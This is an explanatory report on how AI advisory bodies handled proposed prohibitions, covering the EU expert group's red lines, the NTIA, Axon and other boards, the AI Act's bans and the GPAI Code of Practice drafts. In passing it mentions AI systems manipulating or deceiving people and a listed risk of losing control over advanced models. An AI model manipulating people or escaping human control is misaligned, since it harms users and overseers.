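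Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, supports the general point. The members argued about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can, until the last hour of their last meeting. Smuha writes that on this and other highly controversial points, opinions often did not divide along stakeholder lines. The public comments divided in the same way. She helped run the process and had some reason to present it well, but a split among academics fits the reported threats to withdraw. Her examples are general AI and a principle that AI should do good, so her remark can't be assumed to cover the words "red lines".

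A threat by two people to leave could work because the group wanted to publish as a whole. Its rules called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, as is standard for the Commission's expert groups, so no member had a formal veto. But in a simple-majority vote, the other 26 members could not have passed a red line that all 26 industry members opposed. They would have needed to stay united and persuade at least one industry member. Staying united might have been harder, given how the academics split over long-term risks.

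Consensus also applied only to the document as a whole. Its first page states that members do not necessarily agree with every sentence. Smuha reports that all 52 signed and that none used their right to add a dissenting opinion. Their signatures show only that each member preferred this text to a public break with the group.

Metzinger was one of those who signed. In an opinion piece published on the day of the launch, he called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best document on the subject in the world. Extracts from the piece appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. His choice resembles that of the campaigner in the number-line example, who accepts a weak text because it is better than none.

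Lack of time may have mattered too. The group had nine months and nine meetings to prepare two documents, and Smuha notes that it was larger than most Commission expert groups. Members who have spent months on a text and must deliver it within weeks may well settle a dispute over a prohibition by choosing a softer word for it.

### Was it "ethics washing"?

In the same opinion piece, Metzinger accused industry of "ethics washing", which means making ethical commitments to avoid binding regulation. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes him as writing that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out of the guidelines, and he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

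The accusation is partly about motive and partly about effect. The best evidence of motive is the reported behaviour of Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws and, if Pachl is right, also got the red lines removed from the voluntary text. The accusation fits a lobby that opposed both binding rules and strict voluntary ones better than one that opposed only binding rules, though Digitaleurope might simply have thought the bans were wrong.

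The evidence of an effect on legislation is weaker. Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the group interrupted its work on the recommendations for lawmakers because it feared the guidelines would be late. But it finished the recommendations on 26 June 2019, within the month the Commission had asked for. By that summer Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office, so if the aim was to prevent a law, it failed. The documents don't show whether Europe would have had a law sooner without the guidelines.

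Smuha considers the criticism misdirected, since the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines and no expert group can make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. In response to comments, the members set up a small legal task force to remove any wording that seemed to offer ethics in place of law. Smuha's defence is a good answer to the complaint that the guidelines were voluntary but a poor one to the complaint about red lines, because a voluntary document can still state flatly what people should not do.

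After the final guidelines appeared, the civil society group Access Now urged the Commission, in *Algorithmic accountability*, to set Europe's red lines itself. Metzinger also thought that only the new Commission could realistically do so.

### The ban the group recommended in June

Eleven weeks after the guidelines, the same group published its policy and investment recommendations. Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* reports that the group now advised the EU to ban the mass scoring of individuals. The article lists mass surveillance as a second ban, but the recommendations are somewhat softer on that subject. The group asked governments to commit to not engaging in mass surveillance and called for strict rules on surveillance for national security.

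The recommendations refer to the April guidelines for the definition of mass scoring. The passage that the members had demoted to a concern thus became the definition of a prohibition, including its qualifiers and its extension to private actors. Smuha adds that the group also called for lawmakers to explore binding rules on the other critical concerns and to consider making some of the voluntary requirements compulsory for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives.

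In June the group agreed on the word "ban", although its membership and its consensus rule were the same as in April. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides over the words "red lines", were jointly responsible for drafting the recommendations this time. The difference between the two outcomes is therefore hard to explain by company seats or the consensus rule alone.

The group's mandate had changed between the two documents. The guidelines were meant to help practitioners make their systems trustworthy, and a software engineer can do little with a sentence forbidding governments to score citizens. The recommendations advised lawmakers, who can enact a ban, on what laws to pass. Some members may have opposed red lines in the guidelines because they thought the recommendations were the right place for them. The criticism in April may also have made it more embarrassing to omit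 them again.

Company interests could still have influenced which use the group chose to ban. Mass scoring was mainly associated with the Chinese state, and few European firms depended on selling it. Facial recognition was a commercial product, sold at the time by IBM among others. The group applied a balancing test to biometric identification, opposing "unjustified" uses and wanting exceptional ones to be necessary and proportionate. We would expect this difference if companies accept bans on what they don't sell. But police forces and interior ministries also wanted to keep facial recognition, and many members without a commercial interest may have agreed with them.

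After receiving the group's advice, the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 that set out options for regulation but did not list prohibited uses. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that officials had written it without direct input from the group and had not sent the members a copy. In a leaked draft, the Commission had considered banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, but in the published paper it called for a debate on the subject instead. Companies could lobby the Commission but had no seats in it when it dropped the idea of a ban.

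The White Paper did not deal with autonomous weapons. The two philosophers asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence that it had. A simpler explanation is that the EU treaties leave defence largely to the member states, and the Commission had excluded military uses from the paper's scope.

### What became of the list in the AI Act

The prohibitions that the EU finally adopted are in Article 5 of the AI Act, and they reflect the expert group's list unevenly. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, 2025), and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's 2021 proposal had four prohibitions, and the final law has eight. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Burri treats the Act as a case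 of "fuzzy ethics" passing into domestic law.

The red line on citizen scoring survived best in the Act. As described earlier, the Act bans scoring only when it leads to unrelated or disproportionate treatment, so the ban is weaker than the unconditional statement in the December 2018 draft. It is stricter than that draft's list of concerns, however, because it covers companies and makes no exception for consent. A landlord who scored tenants on their social media posts and refused repairs to those who scored badly would violate the ban even if the tenants had agreed to the scoring.

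The red line on identification became a much narrower prohibition. Police may not use live facial recognition or similar biometric systems in public places, except for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

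The search for an abducted child is an innocent use that can justify a qualifier. But a camera used to find one child has to scan everyone who walks past, so a city that wants to use the exception needs the equipment for the practice the Act forbids. The prohibition also does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates as high-risk, or live identification by shops or stadiums, which falls under data protection law.

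Other bans in the Act cover some of this subject. In 2018 the members listed lie detection and reading personality from tiny facial movements among the involuntary methods that worried them. The Act forbids systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. The Commission's 2021 proposal included neither ban.

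Article 50 now requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This is close to what the group had asked for since December 2018, so little was lost after that date. The group had worried that covert AI would let its owners manipulate people on a large scale. Article 5 forbids manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A chatbot that tricks thousands of customers into small purchases might fall outside this ban.

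The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also contains no prohibition based on the long-term risks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and a separate code of practice sets out how they can do so. They remain free to build any of the systems that the group argued over until the end.

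By the time the bans passed, UNESCO's member states had rejected social scoring and civil society groups had campaigned for years. The European Parliament also pushed for several of the additions, so crediting the expert group with the bans would be an overstatement. These events do show that a red line missing from an expert text can return in law, where members of parliament decide by majority vote.

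Companies also influence how the bans are interpreted. The Commission held a public consultation on the prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system before it issued guidelines on the prohibitions. The think tank CEPS (2025) found that industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI made up more than 47.2% of the respondents, and ordinary citizens 5.74%, and it warned of a strong industry bias. Respondents cannot block a guideline the way a member of a consensus group can block a clause. But phrases such as "disproportionate" and "significant harm" leave much to be defined in the guidelines, and most of the examples that officials read probably came from respondents with a commercial interest in those definitions.

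The list of prohibitions can still grow. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that left the existing bans unchanged. In the 2026 negotiations, both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed an additional ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The expert group had no similar concern in 2018, when few people outside research had seen such a system work.

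## Have other AI advisory bodies with company members dropped prohibitions?

The EU's expert group gave up its red lines in one document and recommended a ban in the next, so it is a poor guide to what such bodies usually do. Between 2014 and 2022, five others considered limits on AI: a series of US government talks on facial recognition, a coalition of AI companies and nonprofits, the ethics board of a police supplier, and national commissions in the United States and Germany. The facial recognition talks are the only case in which outsiders can see a proposed prohibition reduced to almost nothing in a negotiated text. The other bodies took no position, openly rejected a ban, recommended one, or gave firm advice that their sponsor ignored.

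### The facial recognition talks in Washington

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, invited companies and their critics to write a code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. According to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Code of Conduct* (2013), the process would be "open, transparent, consensus-driven". The group had no fixed seats, and anyone could attend in person or online. Companies would have been free to ignore the code, but those that publicly adopted it would have had to follow it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break public promises.

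NTIA scheduled eight meetings and hoped for a finished draft in June 2014. Broadcasting & Cable's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions* describes two points on which participants still disagreed a year later: whether to exempt systems that detect fraud and theft, and whether to allow or disallow other uses of facial recognition by default.

The privacy groups thought that in many settings companies should not identify people without their consent. At a minimum, they wanted people to be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name, but they could not get agreement even on that. On 16 June 2015, after 16 months of talks, all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out. They said in a joint statement, EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015), that industry participants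 "were unable to agree on any concrete scenario" in which a company should need consent.

That account comes from the side that left, but it suggests a divided industry more than a united refusal. CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* quotes one of the nine, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, as saying that the trade associations had taken a position "less protective of privacy than the companies they represent". It also quotes Carl Szabo of the trade association NetChoice, who thought the talks had made a lot of progress and could still produce strong standards. An association has to keep all its members, so the most reluctant of them may well set its position, much as in a consensus group.

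The remaining participants finished on 15 June 2016. In the final text, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, companies "are encouraged" to publish their policies and to put up a notice where they use the technology. The text mentions consent only as "voluntary or involuntary enrollment", one of several factors that companies are encouraged to consider. This weakening is close to renaming a ban as a concern. The group also left out all security uses, including those against fraud and theft, so the document doesn't even encourage shops to tell customers when they scan them for suspected shoplifters.

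The outcome was close to what industry had said it would accept. Just after the walkout, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quoted an industry participant who expected agreement on giving users "meaningful control" over who else received their facial data. A year later, the resulting text encouraged companies to offer people some control over sharing that data with outsiders who did not already have it.

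The drafts offer a hint about how this happened. The meeting documents listed in NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* include two competing papers from 2014: an ethical framework by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and "Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Biometric Use" by a biometrics trade association. Six weeks after the walkout, a discussion draft appeared under almost the same title as the trade association's paper. Titles are thin evidence, but they suggest that industry supplied the base text, which is a considerable advantage under consensus. By March 2016, NTIA's *Discussion Draft Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) contained the claim that detailed practices were "not feasible or practical" across so many uses, and that claim stayed in the final text.

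NTIA recorded only that "a group of stakeholders came to consensus". It had sought an enforceable code but accepted general guidelines. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) called the result "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals".

The advocates' exit had little effect, and companies' incentives may explain why. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, argued that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business. Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, gives a legal reason for this. The United States had little federal privacy law or enforcement, so companies that refused a code faced nothing worse. They might even have seen the talks as the penalty, since a code could only add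 to their duties. On this account, the consensus rule did harm because companies lost nothing by failing to agree.

Where law did exist, it was stricter than what the talks produced. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces. In December 2023, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The NTIA group had left out security uses of this kind.

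### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and promised nonprofit members an equal share of the seats on its board. By 2020 it had more than 100 partner organisations. It publishes research and non-binding recommended practices.

The Partnership on AI's work on facial recognition did not produce a proposed rule. After workshops between September 2019 and January 2020, the Partnership published a paper that explained how such systems work, distinguished detecting a face from identifying one, and listed questions for policymakers to ask. The announcement, Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), includes a statement by Access Now, a member, which welcomed the paper and also called for red lines around areas in which nobody should develop or use the technology.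 The Partnership did not adopt those red lines.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020. In its letter, it wrote that "radically differing views between stakeholders" had led to documents of little use to it, and that the Partnership's work could not be reconciled with its demand for an outright ban on biometric mass surveillance. It had also seen no sign that membership changed how companies behaved. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020), the Partnership had taken no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition.

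No published draft contained a ban, so there is no evidence that the Partnership dropped one. A body can also avoid a dispute by choosing a task its members agree on, such as defining terms. Amnesty International, which was also worried about facial recognition, called the meetings "critical in furthering Amnesty's analysis", but an organisation that wanted a prohibition had little reason to stay.

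Some of the Partnership's founding companies went further on their own than the Partnership did. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed it. Most of these were moratoriums, and each company could reverse its own decision. They still fit Bedoya's remark about trade associations, because a company under public pressure can act the same day, without waiting for more reluctant companies.

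### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and chose the first members. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds. Axon's staff, including its chief executive, Rick Smith, joined the discussion at meetings but were not members. The company paid each member up to $15,000 a year. Axon therefore had influence over the board but no votes, and the board could only advise.

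In April 2018, before Axon's board had published anything, 42 civil rights and community groups wrote to the board that some products are "categorically unethical to deploy". Their main example was live face recognition on body cameras. They argued that it would misidentify people, possibly with fatal results, and deter protest, and that no safeguard could make it acceptable. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited onto the board declined.

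In the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board advised Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products, mainly because the technology was "not currently reliable enough". It said the technology should not go on cameras at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board left open whether its use could ever be justified after that. It also said no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without a democratic process, and it refused to endorse any system that police could fully customise.

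This was a moratorium with conditions for lifting it, although the outside groups had asked for a red line. All the members agreed to the report. Their drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member proposed a permanent ban and then dropped it.

Axon accepted the advice on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out, but added its own condition. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes Smith as saying that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". Improvements in the technology weaken an objection based on accuracy but not the outside groups' objection about protest, since a more accurate camera identifies more of the protesters.

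In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the board from the start, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or outside testing. The board no longer exists, so it cannot judge whether the cameras now meet its standard of accuracy.

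Axon's board had broken up over a different product. In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on a drone. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the idea. The board considered only a trial in which police would use the drone where they might otherwise fire a gun. It first designed the safeguards it wanted, which included a human operator, a supervisor's approval before each shot, and a ban on autonomous or lethal versions. It then voted eight to four against going ahead with the trial, even with all those safeguards in place.

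Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones and install them in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings. The board had never considered that use. Nine members resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) confirms the vote and the number who left. The board's size is less certain. The Policing Project's press release of the same day, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), gives 13 members, but the former members' later report gives 12, which matches the number of votes.

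The vote had not stopped the project, but the resignations did, temporarily. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon halted it the day the board members resigned. By the time The Markup published *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the company had bought a maker of military drones.

The board's two decisions allow a rough comparison of consensus and majority voting. Every member agreed to its conditional advice on face recognition, while its advice against even a closely supervised trial of Taser drones passed by majority vote. If the board had required consensus, the four members who favoured the trial could have blocked that advice. The board might then have published only its list of safeguards, which Axon could have read as permission. But the decision rule may not explain the difference, because the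 membership had changed by 2022 and an armed drone raises different concerns from a camera.

### Two government commissions

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce appointed the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included serving executives or researchers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commissioners voted on their final report at a public meeting on 1 March 2021.

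Campaigners had called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The commission rejected a global ban because it thought that states could not agree on a definition or verify compliance, that Russia and China would probably not honour a ban, and that properly tested weapons used on a human commander's authority could comply with the laws of war. It also recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

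The government followed both parts of the advice. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 President Biden and China's Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle. The Pentagon's revised January 2023 policy still permitted autonomous weapons, subject to review and to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The government's position is enough to explain the result, even without company members on the commission. The US government had opposed a ban on autonomous weapons before the commission existed, and Congress had asked how to advance AI for national security, not whether to limit it. Several commissioners' employers sold computing services to the military, so their interests aligned with the government's. Neither the government nor these companies gave up much by accepting the nuclear limit, because it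 restated existing policy and no member's company was selling an automated launch system.

Germany's federal government set up its Data Ethics Commission in 2018 to propose ethical standards and rules for data and algorithms within a year. Most of the 16 members were professors or data protection officials, but they included the president of the Federation of German Industries and the founder of a data analysis company. In its joint opinion, published on 23 October 2019, the commission divided algorithmic systems into five levels by potential for harm. It considered special rules unnecessary for the lowest level and recommended a complete or partial ban for the highest, which covered systems with an "untenable potential for harm".

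Members can easily agree on a category defined by untenable harm, since none of them has to concede that a particular product belongs in it. The commission was more specific elsewhere, giving examples of ethically indefensible uses of data that included total surveillance, the deliberate exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and methods of influencing elections that are incompatible with democracy. One of the commission's members was a head of the country's main industry lobby.

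The ban on the top level lasted. The European Commission cited the German scheme in its 2020 White Paper, and the AI Act of 2024 also puts prohibited practices at the top of its risk scale. In 2021, a new German coalition agreed that EU law should ban biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring by the state. That coalition included different parties, and other groups had pressed for the same bans, so the German commission was only partly responsible.

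### Weak advice, or a sponsor that ignored it

| Body | Members | Decision rule | Limit proposed | Final text | What the sponsor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA talks, 2014–16 | Open to all; nine privacy advocates left in 2015 | Consensus | No identification without consent, at least on a public street | Consent as a factor to consider; security uses left out | NTIA accepted guidelines in place of an enforceable code |
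| Partnership on AI, 2019–20 | More than 100 companies, nonprofits and research bodies | Workshops, then a paper; no vote on a ban | Access Now's red lines on facial recognition | Explanations and questions, with no position on use | Some founding companies set limits of their own |
| Axon board, 2019 | 11 outside experts | Assent of all members | Outside groups' permanent ban on live face recognition on body cameras | No face matching until it is accurate and fair; later use left open | Axon agreed "at this time"; trial in Canada in 2025 |
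| Axon board, 2022 | 12 outside experts | Majority vote, 8 to 4 | No trial of Taser drones | The same, with safeguards in case Axon went ahead | Axon announced the drones, then paused when nine members resigned |
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | 15, several from technology companies | Vote | Campaigners' global ban on autonomous weapons | Ban rejected; human control of nuclear use backed | The government did both |
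| German Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | 16, mostly academics and officials | Joint opinion | Bans on systems with untenable potential for harm | The same | The EU later adopted a scheme with bans at the top |

The NTIA talks are the clearest case of a group whose own text became weak. Stronger support from the sponsor, the Commerce Department, could have helped. Companies would have had a reason to negotiate a consent rule if the department had said it would ask Congress for one should the talks fail.

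In the Taser drone case, by contrast, the board gave a clear answer and Axon ignored it. No change to the board's voting rule or membership would have prevented that. The members' only leverage was publicity, and most of them had to resign to get enough of it. It might have helped if Axon had promised to wait for the board's written reasons before announcing anything, but Axon had already promised to consult the board on new products and, according to the members who resigned, broke that promise.

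The 2019 face recognition advice has both problems. The board softened what outsiders had asked for, and the company later had room to return to the idea. Neither happened with the American commission, which disagreed with a ban and gave reasons that opponents can dispute. Counting its report as weakening would mean treating every refusal to adopt a red line as the loss of one.

### What five cases cannot prove

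People know about most of these disputes because somebody complained, so the known cases can overstate how often advisory bodies drop prohibitions. Suppose 100 bodies consider a ban and 20 of them drop it. Campaigners publicise ten of those 20 cases, but only four of the other 80. A researcher who studied the 14 publicised cases would conclude that 71% of advisory bodies drop prohibitions, when the true figure is 20%.

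The complaints also come from a small group of people and organisations. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed both the 2015 statement on leaving the NTIA talks and the 2022 resignation from Axon's board. Her organisation and Bedoya's centre at Georgetown were among the 42 groups that wrote to that board in 2018. Access Now left the Partnership and had also criticised the EU's expert group. These critics may complain because they know the subject well, but bodies they did not join or follow are less likely to appear in any list of cases.

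Secrecy can hide an advisory board's successes as well as its failures. Members of the Axon AI Ethics Board signed agreements not to discuss any technology that the company does not bring to production, so if they talked Axon out of a product at the design stage, the public would not hear about it from them. The board wrote in 2019 that its discussions appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but it could not describe most of them. One publicly known success is that Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected.

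Few bodies publish drafts, and of the five, only NTIA's website lists a long series of them. The American commission resisted opening its records until a federal court ruled, in 2019 and 2020, that freedom of information and open meetings laws applied to it. Nobody has a full list of AI advisory bodies from which to draw a random sample.

The five cases can still refute sweeping claims. The German commission shows that a group with industry members can recommend bans, and Axon's board shows that a majority vote for a firm limit does not always restrain a company. But the five cases cannot show how often prohibitions are weakened, or how much of that is due to company members.

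### Studies of industry influence

Broader studies avoid some of these problems, though none compares drafts. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, and three colleagues, examines regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, who worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, as a way industry influences policy. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information.

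If the experts are right about agenda-setting, many limits are dropped before anyone drafts them, as may have happened at the Partnership on AI. But the interviews record what 17 informed people believed. A company would also use several of the channels they described, such as supplying information, to honestly correct a mistaken proposal. The study does not show how often industry got the outcome it wanted.

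*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers a wider sample outside AI. It was published by MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that had spent a decade evaluating multi-stakeholder initiatives, and it reviews 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies, many in industries such as farming, forestry and mining. It concludes that they had not proved effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy, although they could help participants learn and build trust. Only 13% had representatives of the affected people on their governing bodies. MSI Integrity did not select the 40 initiatives on the basis of complaints, so its evidence on membership is stronger than the evidence from the five AI bodies. Its conclusion about effectiveness is less certain, because nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved without the initiatives.

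Access Now's reasons for leaving the Partnership closely match that verdict. It had enjoyed the meetings and learned from its peers, but had not seen companies change. The verdict fits Axon's board less well, because its members could point to several decisions the company had changed on their advice.

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a census in AI, but it covers only finished documents. It coded 112 ethics documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019, for their coverage of 25 topics. Documents from governments and nonprofits covered more topics than those from companies, engaged more with law and regulation, and came from more participatory processes. This suggests that companies writing alone prefer narrower texts that engage less with law. The study does not show what happens when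 companies and their critics must write a text together. It also does not show which documents contain prohibitions, since a document can cover all 25 topics without forbidding anything.

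## What changed between drafts of the European code for general-purpose AI models?

Between 2024 and 2025, AI companies and their critics both helped shape the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but neither had a vote on it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on the companies that provide these models, and they can follow the code to show that they meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies that decline have to show compliance in other ways and may face closer scrutiny.

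The Act bans certain uses of AI in Article 5, separately from the code, which bans none. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and deals with "systemic risks", which the Act defines as large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of such models. But the drafters still had to settle which dangers every company must look for and at what level of danger it must stop, and these questions resemble a dispute over red lines.

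### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

Five chairs and eight vice-chairs wrote the code. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, selected them for their expertise and independence. They could not have financial interests in the matter. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, were responsible for the safety chapter.

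The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that about 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops. They could comment on each draft in writing, and the chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. In the Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), officials promised that the final text would reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into practice convincingly. The chairs decided what that meant for each clause, and no participant could block one. Consensus would hardly have been possible on this scale, because a clause would survive only 37% of the time if each of 1,000 participants had a 0.1% chance of blocking it.

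Model providers had more access to the chairs than other participants did, because the chairs led separate workshops for them. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the Commission again offered dedicated workshops to providers and member state representatives. For civil society groups and companies that build on other firms' models, it said only that the chairs planned to invite them to additional workshops. The chairs had good reason to meet providers, who have information about their own testing that nobody else can supply, but the meetings also gave providers more chances to argue for softer wording.

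Companies had no vote on the code, but they had some leverage, because a code that no leading developer signed would have been of little use. They could not keep things as they were by refusing. The Act's duties applied with or without a code, and the Commission could impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. When the American talks on facial recognition failed, by contrast, companies lost nothing.

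### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft, of 14 November 2024, listed systemic risks on which providers had to base their assessments. The law firm Latham & Watkins counts six, the last being large-scale discrimination. Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists this risk as "large-scale illegal discrimination", so the chairs had included only illegal discrimination from the start.

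| Version | Risks every provider had to assess | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list |
| December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research placed under loss of human oversight | On the compulsory list, excluding deliberate misuse |
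| March 2025 | Cyber offence; the four kinds of weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | In an appendix of risks "for potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when listing possible risks |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave two examples of how a model could discriminate on a large scale. Many organisations might use it for important automated decisions, or developers might build products on it that all inherit its biases. The draft put other risks to fundamental rights, such as surveillance and sexual images made without consent, on a second list that providers only had to consider.

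The chairs moved discrimination to that second list in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This weakened its status about as much as moving a clause to an optional annex would. They said they had narrowed the compulsory list to risks specific to the most advanced models. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as data protection law, dealt with them better.

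Critics slightly overstated the case when they called the second list optional. The March draft required a provider to assess any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to its model's advanced capabilities, but the provider judged whether a risk met those conditions.

The final text of 10 July 2025, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, partly reversed the change. Providers must now list possible risks of five types, including risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. They then analyse each risk and decide which are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories are expected to go through this process for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. The chairs also expanded the sources of risk that providers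 consider to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

So a company must now consider discrimination. But after listing it, the company can conclude that less advanced models discriminate too and assess it no further, which it cannot do for the four compulsory risks.

The Act's wording supports the chairs' decision to remove discrimination from the compulsory list. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a fairly simple program can rank job applicants unfairly. However, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of these risks. The chairs also applied their test somewhat unevenly, since they kept manipulation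 on the list even though simple models can write manipulative messages.

European equality law still forbids the discrimination, but the change removed the developer's firm duty to look for it before thousands of other companies build on the model. An employer who buys a hiring tool based on such a model is much less likely than the developer to find the bias. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including hiring software, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them. A delay would weaken the chairs' argument that other rules would cover the problem.

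The chairs also narrowed the compulsory risk of manipulation between March and July. The March draft offered as guidance that the risk existed unless a provider could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that its model would enable the manipulative techniques covered by the Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans. The final text drops this link to the bans and concerns manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a provider could more easily treat the manipulation of a few vulnerable users as outside its scope.

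### Who decides what is unacceptable?

In December 2024, the chairs wanted every provider to set a level at which each risk it identified would be unacceptable, "potentially in the absence of" safeguards. Providers would choose the level themselves but would have to justify it and follow any guidance from the AI Office. Where possible, all providers would use a "fixed and comparable scale".

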